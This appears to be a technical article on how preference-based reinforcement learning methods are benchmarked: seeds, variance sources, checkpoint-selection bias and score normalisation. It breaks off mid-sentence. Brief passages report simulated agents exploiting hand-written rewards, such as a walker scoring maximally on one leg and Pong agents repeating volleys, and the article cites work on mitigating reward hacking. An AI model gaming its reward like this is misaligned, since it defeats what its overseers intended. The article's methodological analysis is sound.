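# Statistical reliability of cross-task comparisons in preference-based reinforcement learning

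## How preference-based reinforcement learning methods are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to maximize the total reward. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and a plausible function can still lead to unwanted behavior. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained a simulated two-legged walker on its standard hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

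Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the written reward with comparisons. A teacher picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, and the agent learns from many such judgments. Lee and colleagues used 200 judgments from a human to get the walker to use both legs. The field overlaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a term now familiar from language models. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat the latter as the wider category because it also includes ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback.

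Papers that propose a new preference-based method usually claim that it beats older ones on a few simulated tasks. The reliability of that claim depends on every step of the experiment, from the first pair of clips to the final average.

### The training loop

Most methods follow the pattern that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out. Three processes run side by side:

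1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, which are records of observations and actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The method cuts pairs of clips, or segments, out of those trajectories and sends them to the teacher.
3. The method fits the reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each observation and action, to all the answers collected so far.

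In these experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds. The teacher could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or call them incomparable, which removed the pair from the data.

The step from answers to rewards uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Call the two clips $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and let $\hat r$ be the reward model. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ is

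$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ of a clip. Only the difference between the two sums matters. If they are equal, the predicted probability is 50%; if $\sigma^1$ leads by 1 it is about 73%, and if it leads by 3 about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with a gap in points standing for a chance of winning.

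The teacher's answer is a pair of weights $y$: (1, 0) for the clip $\sigma^0$, (0, 1) for $\sigma^1$, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Training makes the cross-entropy loss as small as possible, averaged over the stored answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\, y(0) \log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y(1) \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) \,\right]$$

If the model gives $\sigma^1$ an 88% chance of being chosen, the loss on that pair is about 0.13 when the teacher chooses $\sigma^1$ and about 2.1 when the teacher chooses $\sigma^0$. A confident wrong prediction therefore produces a large gradient for the network's parameters.

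Adding the same constant to the predicted reward at every step doesn't change the formula's predicted probabilities for clips of equal length. The level of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before using it. Learned rewards from two methods, or from two runs of one method, are not comparable, so a comparison needs an outside measure of how good the final behaviour is.

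The policy determines which clips the teacher sees, the teacher's answers shape the reward model, and the reward model shapes the next policy. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues broke this loop by gathering all queries at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true objective, because the agent's behaviour moved away from what the early clips had shown. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over.

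### Why programs stand in for people

Experiments with human teachers are hard to repeat because each run takes up people's time. In Christiano and colleagues' study, each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and every curve for human feedback shows a single run. On one robot task, the curve is uneven because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. One such run is not enough to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the contractor's labelling.

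Papers mostly use a simulated teacher, a program that answers each query from the task's built-in reward. The agent does not see this ground-truth reward during training, and the researchers use it again at the end to score the policy. With a simulated teacher, Christiano and colleagues could average over five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games.

Experiments with simulated teachers rank methods by how well they learn from a program. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. A ranking can therefore be statistically sound without holding for human teachers, and it can also hold for them without being statistically sound.

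### Online and offline settings

In the online setting, the method queries the teacher during training about the current agent's behaviour. In the offline setting, researchers start with a fixed set of trajectories and preference labels. A typical offline method fits a reward model to the labels once, uses it to assign rewards to the stored trajectories, and trains a policy on them without further interaction with the environment. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preferences.

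Fixed data make comparisons easier to organise, since every method can learn from the same labels. They also make it easier to use real human answers, which people need to give only once. Kaufmann and colleagues point to two such datasets for control tasks, Uni-RLHF and a set of human preferences for the standard task suites D4RL and Robosuite. They also report a warning from earlier work that many existing offline benchmarks suit preference learning badly because their reward functions are too simple. A method could do well on such a task with a poor reward model, so a good score would be weak evidence of how well it learns from preferences.

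Papers do not all use the term "offline" in the same way. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) applies it to any method that trains on examples saved in a buffer, including PEBBLE. PEBBLE queries its teacher and collects new experience throughout training, so it is an online method in the sense used here. Its reuse of old experience is usually called "off-policy".

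### B-Pref, the common online test bed

Until 2021, each group chose its own tasks, teachers and numbers of queries, which made results from different papers hard to compare. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposed a shared benchmark of four tasks. In Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated body with two or four legs has to walk. In Button Press and Sweep Into, from the Meta-world collection, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The agent observes positions and movements rather than camera images, and the ground-truth reward gives graded credit for partial progress.

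Earlier simulated teachers never made mistakes. B-Pref adds five imperfect teachers, each differing from the perfect one in a single way, so that experimenters can see the effect of each flaw.

| Teacher | How it answers a query |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the clip with the higher total ground-truth reward |
| Stoc | Draws its answer at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the ground-truth reward |
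| Mistake | Gives the Oracle's answer, but flips it with probability 0.1 |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip reaches a minimum total reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, by a factor of 0.9 for each step back from the end |

Two of the teachers, Stoc and Mistake, give wrong answers. Stoc errs mostly on close pairs and almost never when one clip is far better, whereas Mistake gets one answer in ten wrong however obvious the choice. Myopic uses a factor of 0.9, so in a clip of 50 steps, the length B-Pref uses for the walking tasks, the first step carries only about 0.6% of the weight of the last. Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for Skip and Equal at a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a stretch as long as the clip. As the agent improves, Skip therefore becomes more demanding and Equal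 becomes readier to call a tie. Two runs of the same method can thus have different thresholds at the same point in training.

Each experiment also has a fixed query budget, the maximum number of comparisons a method may use. For PEBBLE, the budgets were 500, 1,000 or 2,000 queries over ten sessions on the walking tasks, and 10,000 or 20,000 queries over 200 sessions on the robot-arm tasks. Four tasks and six teachers make 24 settings, and varying the budget adds more. A claim that one method is better "on B-Pref" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the settings.

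The benchmark's first contestants were two methods that still serve as reference points:

- **PrefPPO** is the loop of Christiano and colleagues with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as its learning algorithm, which trains only on fresh experience from the current policy.
- **PEBBLE** first lets the agent explore without any teacher, so that its early clips are varied enough to compare. It then trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, and recomputes the rewards on all of that experience whenever the reward model changes.

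The names PEBBLE and PrefPPO do not fully specify a method. In the original PEBBLE experiments, PEBBLE normally collected preferences on pairs its reward model was least certain about, while PrefPPO used pairs on which several reward models disagreed and, in its main version, had no exploration phase. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave both methods the exploration phase and the disagreement rule, and tuned each method separately for each task. This makes B-Pref the fairer test of the two learning algorithms. The claim "PEBBLE beats PrefPPO" therefore refers to somewhat different programs in the two papers.

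### From runs to a ranking

A run is one independent execution of a method on one task, from the random initialisation of its networks to the final policy. Researchers start each run with a different seed, the number that initialises the random number generators. Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly between executions, although "run" and "seed" are often used interchangeably.

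Each run yields one score. On B-Pref's walking tasks, for example, the score is the agent's return relative to that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. Testing a method on $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each produces an $M \times N$ table of scores, in which $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$. Each method has its own table. To rank the methods, a paper reduces each table, or each row (one per task), to a single number and orders the methods by those numbers. Some papers average all the scores, while others compare the methods task by task and count wins. For each task, B-Pref reports the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

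The tables below are invented, with $M = 4$ and $N = 3$, to show how little can separate two methods.

| Task | Method A, runs 1 to 3 | Mean | Method B, runs 1 to 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.92, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.71, 0.35, 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55, 0.62, 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Button Press | 0.95, 1.00, 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.90 |
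| Sweep Into | 0.60, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.45 |
| All tasks | | 0.74 | | 0.70 |

Method A wins on every task and leads overall by 0.04. But if A's third run on Sweep Into had failed as its second did, scoring 0.10 instead of 0.80, A's overall mean would have fallen to 0.68 and B would have come first. A paper that reported only the means would not show readers that one run out of 24 could change the ranking.

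A published ranking should at least stay the same if researchers repeat every run with new random seeds and keep the tasks, teacher, budget and code unchanged. A ranking that fails this test cannot support general claims, and even one that passes may not hold on a fifth task or with a human teacher. More runs would make rankings more reliable but take more computing time. PEBBLE and B-Pref both used ten runs per setting in their main experiments, which is at the high end of ordinary practice.

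The notation of $M$ tasks and $N$ runs, and most of the tools for answering the question, come from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They found that three to ten runs per task were the norm in deep reinforcement learning, and that papers commonly compared averages without stating their uncertainty. They proposed statistical methods that work with a handful of runs and provided a free software library, *rliable*, which B-Pref already uses. However, the benchmarks they examined all supply the reward directly, whereas a preference-based agent has to learn it from queries that differ from run to run.

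## Where the variation between runs comes from

In ordinary reinforcement learning, two runs of the same method on the same task differ because the policy network starts from different random parameters, the agent tries different actions, and episodes begin in different states. In preference-based methods, runs also differ because the reward model starts from different random parameters, the teacher compares different randomly chosen clips, and, in some experiments, the teacher makes random errors. In online training, the sources that enter a run earlier affect the later ones.

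### The sources in order

A reward model's parameters start at random values, so the rewards it assigns before the teacher answers any queries are arbitrary. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these initial rewards on small gridworlds, where an agent moves square by square from the top left corner to a goal in the bottom right. A simulated teacher prefers the path that stays closer to the goal. They ran PEBBLE with DQN, a learning algorithm for tasks with a few discrete actions, in place of SAC. Standard initialisation schemes can draw a network's parameters from a uniform distribution, but the resulting rewards are far from uniform. Some squares had high peaks with lower rewards around them, and the pattern was different for each of the three seeds.

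The agent performed much better when the initial reward map happened to align with the goal. Verma and Kambhampati trace the effect to the first queries. The initial rewards influence where the agent goes, and therefore which clips the teacher sees. Many early pairs show two nearly identical paths. Many different reward models can also fit a small number of answers, so the starting point affects which model training reaches.

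Their remedy uses the states that the agent visits during PEBBLE's exploration phase. Before the first query, they train the reward model to output the same constant $\epsilon$ on all of those states, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \sum_{s} \left| \hat r(s) - \epsilon \right|$$

With $\epsilon = 0.4$ on a 7 by 7 grid, runs varied less than under every other scheme except one, which set all parameters to zero and learned poorly. However, each scheme had only three runs. With so few, one standard deviation has to be about six times the other before an F-test, the usual test for comparing two spreads, detects a difference at the 5% level. The maps show clearly that the initial rewards depend on the seed. The evidence that evening them out makes results more stable is much weaker and comes from two gridworlds.

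Next, the method chooses which pairs of clips to show the teacher. Some methods pick pairs at random, and others pick pairs on which several reward models disagree. That disagreement depends on the models' random starting parameters. In both cases, two runs with the same teacher get preferences about different pairs.

The teacher's answers also add randomness if it is a Mistake teacher, but not if it is an Oracle teacher, whose answer is determined by the pair. On Walker-walk, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) collected labels in batches of 100 and, in one condition, flipped 10% of them at random. Such a batch has ten wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of three. In about one run in eight, the first batch would have at most five wrong labels or at least fifteen.

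Some simulated teachers make errors that depend on the run. One flips the labels on pairs for which the current reward model predicts nearly equal rewards, so two runs with different reward models get errors on different kinds of pairs. Human teachers add more variation, because people disagree with one another and the same person may judge a pair differently on another day.

The policy network starts from random parameters, and the agent explores by sampling its actions. Methods such as PEBBLE also train on randomly sampled batches of stored experience. The environment contributes random starting positions and, on some tasks, random events during an episode.

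Hardware is the last source. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between executions. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over many thousands of updates, a difference of that size can lead to a different policy.

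### How online training enlarges early differences

Two online preference-based runs learn from different examples, whereas in ordinary supervised learning two networks with different starting parameters still share the same ones. Suppose that in one run of a walking task, the early reward model happens to give slightly more reward for leaning forward, while in another run it gives more for lifting a leg. The two policies practise different movements, so the two teachers compare different clips. The first reward model becomes accurate about ways of leaning but learns almost nothing about legs. Its next policy leans even more, so the clips in the next queries show even more leaning.

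New labels can also correct early errors, which is what the training loop is meant to do. If each of ten query sessions narrowed the gap between two runs by 20%, about a tenth of the gap would remain at the end, whereas widening it by 20% each time would leave it about six times its original size. The same method may narrow some gaps and widen others. A run whose early clips include some progress gets informative labels and improves, while a run whose clips are all equally bad learns little from its labels.

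The step from reward to policy can add to the variation between runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use preferences to correct a hand-written reward function. They found that the performance of several competing methods fluctuated or declined with more preferences, and attributed this to small changes in the reward function causing large changes in policy performance.

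In offline training, an error in the reward model still affects the policy, but the policy does not affect the stored trajectories or labels. This removes one way for differences between runs to grow. Offline runs also share much of their data, which makes the spread between them harder to interpret.

### How large the spread is

Li, Kethireddy and Das ran each method five times per setting and published means and standard deviations. The table gives their results for PEBBLE with 10% of labels flipped at random. Hammer is a Meta-world task in which a robot arm must drive in a nail, and HalfCheetah-run is a running task from the DeepMind Control Suite.

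| Task | Mean return | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-run | 635.41 | 55.39 | 9% |
| Walker-walk | 864.22 | 87.11 | 10% |
| Hammer | 2477.78 | 462.06 | 19% |
| Quadruped-walk | 267.60 | 92.96 | 35% |
| Button Press | 2216.16 | 1061.03 | 48% |
| Sweep Into | 849.86 | 934.31 | 110% |

Variation between runs depends heavily on the task. Five runs may give a fairly precise estimate of PEBBLE's average on Walker-walk but a very imprecise one on Sweep Into.

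The Sweep Into scores must also be lopsided around their mean of 850. The built-in reward on this task is never negative, so no run can score below zero. Five scores placed symmetrically around 850 could therefore have a standard deviation of at most 850, and the reported value is higher. Two runs near 1,870 and three near 170 would give the published mean and standard deviation, and so would one run near 2,520 and four near 430. The paper does not list the individual scores, so readers cannot tell which pattern is closer to the actual scores.

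Like PEBBLE, other methods vary widely between runs. On Sweep Into with the same share of wrong labels, SURF, which adds labels from its own reward model, scored 1,432 ± 1,452. RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree, scored 667 ± 564. RIME, which tries to filter out wrong labels, did much better at 3,467 ± 1,219. At higher error rates, RIME averaged 1,331 with 20% of labels flipped and 1,718 with 30%. The standard deviation at 30% was 2,078, so the increase is more likely due to chance than to the additional wrong labels.

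The size of the spread may also depend on the kind of error, but five runs are too few to establish that. For RIME on HalfCheetah-run, the standard deviation was 84 with random errors and 222 with errors on the pairs with the closest reward-model scores. For PEBBLE on the same task, the corresponding figures were 55 and 58.

Readers also have to check what a "±" stands for. The standard deviation describes how far single runs lie from their mean. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, describes how uncertain the mean is. Li, Kethireddy and Das give standard deviations in their tables and standard errors on their main learning curves. With five runs, the standard error is smaller by a factor of 2.2, so the same results look more precise on the curves than in the tables.

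### Runs that either solve the task or fail

A mean and standard deviation summarize scores well when most of them lie close to the mean. On many control tasks, scores instead form two groups, because a run either finds a solution or never does.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of variation between runs. The study used a language model to rewrite ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, then tested the resulting programs with the reward given directly rather than through preferences. One test was MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent loses a point per step, and the episode ends after 200 steps, so an episode in which the car never reaches the top scores −200. One program averaged −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten.

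In the set of ten, eight runs solved the task, scoring between −153.9 and −120.6 with an average of about −131, and two failed. The earlier set of three runs had included two failures. If each run has an 80% chance of success, three runs can easily give very different averages:

| Failures among three runs | Probability | Typical average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
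| 3 | 1% | −200 |

About one experiment in ten would therefore look at least as bad as the first, even with nothing wrong in the program or the code. The 80% is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten runs.

The usual summary of the ten runs is −144.9 ± 29.2, which suggests scores between about −174 and −116. No run scored as high as the upper end of that range. The lower end falls between −154 and −200, where no run scored, and both failures lie outside the range. A more informative summary is that eight of the ten runs solved the task and averaged −131.

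Several robot-arm tasks in *RLDiscover* show the same pattern. On a pick-and-place task, one program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, which the paper summarises as 964.7 ± 1,359.5, although no run scored close to 965. On a peg insertion task, another program scored 4,607.0, 2.7 and 4,617.0. Limits on the score cause a related problem. On CartPole, a balancing task with a maximum score of 500, two runs reached the maximum and one scored 353.6. The summary of 451.2 ± 69.0 extends to 520, which is above the maximum.

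Like Sweep Into, these robot-arm tasks come from Meta-world. Before any rewriting, the standard algorithm scored 25.7, 5.3 and 3,424.7 on peg insertion, with a mean of 1,152 and a standard deviation of 1,607. These runs learned from the true reward, so some runs can score far higher than others even without a learned reward model. PEBBLE's result on Sweep Into also has a standard deviation above its mean. A mix of solved and failed runs would explain it, but this is a guess without the individual scores.

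### What a new seed changes

Repeating a run with a new seed shows only the variation from the sources that the seed resamples, which differ between experiments. The table compares a typical online experiment, where a simulated teacher makes random errors, with an offline experiment that gives every run the same stored trajectories and human labels.

| Source | Online, simulated teacher | Offline, one set of human labels |
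|---|---|---|
| Reward model's starting parameters | New | New |
| Clips in the queries | New | Same |
| Labels | New | Same |
| Policy's starting parameters | New | New |
| Trajectories used for training | New | Same |
| Rounding on graphics processors | Can vary even with the same seed | Can vary even with the same seed |
| Code and settings | Same | Same |

The sources of randomness that change with the seed differ between papers, so "five seeds" can describe quite different experiments. Using the same seed for two methods also does not make their runs comparable one by one, because the methods use random numbers at different points and their runs soon have little in common.

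The code is the same in both columns, but changing it can affect results more than anything the seed controls. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five published implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three beat human players in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. When the team repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of another algorithm, two of the three outcomes they checked flipped.

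Small choices in the code can change the results. In a pilot study of DQN, Hundal and colleagues gave five implementations the same settings and still got very different learning curves. One library began reducing the agent's random exploration immediately, whereas another waited until much later in training. Li, Ge and colleagues compared two implementations of SAC, the algorithm PEBBLE uses, with the same network size and settings. On a simulated running task, their own version scored 5,094 on average and a public version scored 11,002.

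A difference in code shifts every run of a method in the same direction, so extra runs do not average it out. If a paper takes its new method from one code base and the competing method from another, even a hundred seeds per method cannot separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the code.

### Separating label sets, reward fits and policy runs

Reusing one set of human labels creates a similar problem. Different annotators, or the same annotators comparing different pairs, would have produced different labels, and each set might slightly help or hurt a method. If every run uses the same set, that effect is the same in all of them and adds nothing to the spread between runs. The error bars then include the variation from repeating the training on those labels but not the variation from collecting new ones.

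A simple model makes the size of the problem visible. Treat a run's score as a long-run average plus three independent random effects: one for the label set, one for the fit of the reward model to those labels, and one for the policy run on that reward model. Call their standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{label}}$, $\sigma_{\text{fit}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{policy}}$. Suppose an experiment uses $K$ label sets, fits $J$ reward models to each, and trains $I$ policies on each reward model. The variance of the overall mean is then

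$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2}{KJ} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2}{KJI}$$

and its square root is the standard error. Each source shrinks only with the number of times the experiment redraws it. More policy runs reduce the last term and leave the label term as it was.

Take an invented method whose scores run from 0 to 100, with standard deviations of 8 for the label set, 6 for the reward fit and 10 for the policy run. A paper uses one label set and does eight runs, each with a new reward fit and a new policy. The spread between those runs reflects only the fits and the policies, so their standard deviation will be around $\sqrt{6^2 + 10^2} \approx 11.7$. Dividing by $\sqrt{8}$ gives a reported standard error of about 4.1. Once a new label set is allowed for, the standard error is

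$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{1} + \frac{6^2}{8} + \frac{10^2}{8}} = \sqrt{81} = 9.0$$

The reported figure is less than half of that. Other ways of arranging the runs give very different results:

| Design | Reported standard error | Standard error with new labels allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 label set, 1 reward fit, 8 policy runs | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| 1 label set, 8 reward fits, 1 policy run each | 4.1 | 9.0 |
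| 1 label set, 80 reward fits, 1 policy run each | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| 8 label sets, 1 reward fit and 1 policy run each | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With one label set, going from eight runs to eighty makes the reported error bar about three times smaller but barely improves the estimate of performance on new labels. Eight runs on eight label sets give a better estimate than eighty runs on one. Their reported standard error is larger than 4.1, but it correctly measures the uncertainty about performance on new labels.

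These figures apply to the average score of one method. If two methods learn from the same set of labels and that set helps both equally, its effect cancels in the difference between their averages. The effect does not cancel if the set suits one method better, for instance because it contains many wrong labels and only one method filters them. Results from a single label set cannot show which is happening.

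Online experiments with a simulated teacher largely avoid this problem because every run collects its own labels. Each complete run redraws all three effects, so the ordinary standard error covers them together. The formula is less suited to online experiments because the policy helps determine the labels, so the three effects are no longer independent.

Researchers can estimate each source of variation separately by repeating one stage and holding the earlier ones fixed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this for the last stage by training new policies on a repaired reward function with different random seeds. The resulting spread measures how much policy training varies on one reward function and excludes the variation from new preferences. To measure the label effect directly, researchers have to collect at least a second set of labels. Without new labels, they can resample the stored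 pairs with replacement and train on each resampled set. This roughly shows how much the selection of pairs matters, but it cannot show what different annotators would have answered.

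## How a training run is turned into a score

Researchers pause a training run at regular intervals, let the current policy act for a few episodes without learning, and record its average return or success rate. A run with a hundred such evaluations yields a hundred numbers, which must be reduced to one score for the results table. Researchers therefore choose which evaluations count, convert the result to a scale shared across tasks, and decide which settings and runs to report. Each choice can favour one method before scores are averaged across tasks.

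### Which checkpoint counts

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy at one moment in training. Its score is an estimate, because episodes start differently and their outcomes vary. If a policy succeeds in half of all episodes and researchers test it on 25 episodes, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The test conditions also affect the score. Agarwal and colleagues found that the code for DrQ, a method for Atari games, made the agent pick a random action 5% of the time during evaluation instead of the standard 0.1%. They listed DrQ's results under the two settings as separate entries.

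The simplest rule is to report the score of the last checkpoint, after an amount of training fixed in advance. Averaging the last few checkpoints measures nearly the same thing with less noise. Averaging over the whole learning curve rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy. In all three rules, the choice of checkpoints does not depend on their scores.

Reporting the best checkpoint does look at the scores, and this biases the result upwards. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of the ten will usually be one that had good luck, and on average it lies 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The excess grows with the number of candidates:

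| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the highest score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

With several runs, the order of operations also matters. The invented scores below come from three runs whose policies are all about equally good from the first checkpoint to the last.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
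|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 62 | 75 | 70 | 81 | 66 | 68 |
| Run 2 | 74 | 66 | 79 | 65 | 70 | 69 |
| Run 3 | 68 | 72 | 64 | 70 | 80 | 67 |
| Average of the runs | 68 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 72 | 68 |

Using the last checkpoint gives a score of 68. Averaging each run's best checkpoint (81, 79 and 80) gives 80. Averaging the runs first and then taking the highest point of the average curve gives 72, because the runs rarely have lucky evaluations at the same checkpoint. Smoothing the average curve over three neighbouring checkpoints lowers its highest point to 71.7.

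Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, chose the smoothed version. They compared their method, which trains a policy directly on preferences by supervised learning, with P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Supervised methods can overfit if training goes on too long, while P-IQL often needs much longer to reach that point. A fixed stopping time could therefore penalise their method for overfitting. They considered the average of each run's best checkpoint, a rule they had seen in work on imitation learning, too optimistic. Their procedure for tasks with position and movement data was:

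1. Evaluate the policy on 25 episodes every 5,000 training steps.
2. Average each score with those of neighbouring checkpoints, eight in all, so that each point rests on 200 episodes.
3. Average the resulting curves over the seeds.
4. Report the highest point.

Each method was trained with four seeds for 500,000 steps each, or about 100 checkpoints per seed. The table shows how much each rule would add to the score if all 100 checkpoints had a true success rate of 50% and the test episodes were the only source of noise.

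| Rule | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 0 |
| Average of each run's best checkpoint | 25 |
| Highest point of the average curve | 13 |
| Highest point of the smoothed average curve | 3 to 4 |

The real excess differs from these figures. Success rates usually rise during training, so fewer checkpoints are likely to produce the maximum, but the policy also fluctuates, which adds noise. Smoothing still removes most of the bias, but not all. Hejna and colleagues bold every result within 1% of the best, a smaller margin than the excess that remains after smoothing in this example.

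If two methods have equally noisy curves and the same number of seeds, the excess is about the same for both and largely cancels in a comparison. If one method's curve fluctuates twice as much, its excess is twice as large, so a rule based on the maximum can favour a less stable method. It also favours a method with fewer seeds, because its average curve is noisier. A fair comparison therefore requires more than using the same rule for every method.

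Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, used the same approach for SARA, an offline method designed to tolerate wrong labels. They tested each policy on 10 episodes every five epochs, averaged the last eight evaluations, averaged over eight seeds and took the highest point. They scored every method they ran this way. According to them, earlier papers either give no details of how they computed the score or average each seed's maximum, which can inflate it. Because they don't name the papers, their remark isn't evidence against any particular ranking, but it is a reason to check each paper's scoring rule.

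Their "±" values need care as well. For each seed, Rajaram and colleagues compute the variance over 80 test episodes. They average these variances, add the variance between the seeds' mean scores, and take the square root:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{across}}^2}$$

The total standard deviation describes how much single episodes vary. If the standard deviation is 30 within seeds and 5 across them, the total is 30.4, even though the runs' average scores are close together. On tasks where a simulated hand turns a pen, normalised returns in one set of ten test episodes ranged from below zero to 179. To judge how precisely eight runs determine a method's average, readers need the standard deviation across seeds, $\sigma_{\text{across}}$, and the total gives only an upper limit for it.

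Every rule that picks the best checkpoint has a further weakness in preference-based learning, because researchers find that checkpoint using the ground-truth reward or success rate, which the method is supposed to do without. Someone training a robot from human judgments has no such score to use in deciding when to stop. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes training can reasonably stop before overfitting begins. Researchers who report the last checkpoint can avoid this assumption if they fix the length of training in advance.

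### Two published gains that came mostly from a maximum

Agarwal and colleagues measured how such rules affected results on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that gives an agent only two to three hours of game time to practise. The agents receive the game's reward directly, but the scoring problem is the same. Two methods, CURL and SUNRISE, had reported gains on this benchmark over an older method, DER.

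Each published score for CURL was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above CURL's published figures. With 100 runs per game and the standard rule, which tests the policy after training, their data strongly supported DER as the better method, the reverse of the published ranking.

SUNRISE's developers tried eight configurations with three runs each and reported the best configuration separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this procedure with DER, varying only a dummy setting that had no effect on the program, so all eight configurations were identical. Picking the best of the eight still raised DER's score by enough to account for much of SUNRISE's reported improvement.

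The earlier table shows why the effect is so large. The standard deviation of a three-run average is that of a single run divided by 1.7, and the best of eight such averages is about 0.8 single-run standard deviations too high. Because SUNRISE selected the best average separately for each game, every game's score was biased upward. Averaging over 26 games reduces random noise but does not remove this bias, because it is in the same direction for every game.

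Agarwal and colleagues argue that "run the method $N$ times and keep the best" is a different method, which needs $N$ times as much training. They are responding to a defence of reporting the best run, which is that a user could also train several policies and keep the best. The result of this longer procedure is also random, so a single maximum over $N$ runs is only one sample, and testing the procedure properly requires repeating all of it several times.

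### Putting tasks on a common scale

A return of 800 may be excellent on one task and poor on another, so researchers rescale returns before combining tasks. For B-Pref's walking tasks, Lee and colleagues define the score as a ratio:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-based method}}{\text{average return of RL with the ground-truth reward}}$$

For the robot-arm tasks they use the success rate, which already runs from 0 to 1 and needs no reference agent.

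D4RL, the collection of stored trajectories behind many offline comparisons, uses two reference points:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\text{random}}}{x_{\text{expert}} - x_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $x$ is the policy's return, $x_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a policy that acts at random, and $x_{\text{expert}}$ is the return of an expert policy. The random policy scores 0, the expert scores 100, and a policy that beats the expert scores above 100.

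Poor policies score differently on the two scales. If random behaviour earns 300 on a task where the reference agent earns 900, it scores 0.33 on B-Pref's ratio and 0 on D4RL's scale. A ratio is also misleading when returns are negative. On the MountainCar task described earlier, a failed run earns −200 and a successful one about −131. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.53, which makes the failure look better than the success. The walking tasks avoid this problem because their rewards are never negative.

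In B-Pref's ratio, the denominator is an average over training runs and so has an error of its own. Suppose a preference-based method averages 810 with a standard error of 40, and the reference agent averages 900 with a standard error of 60. The ratio is 0.90. If the two averages are independent, their relative errors combine roughly as

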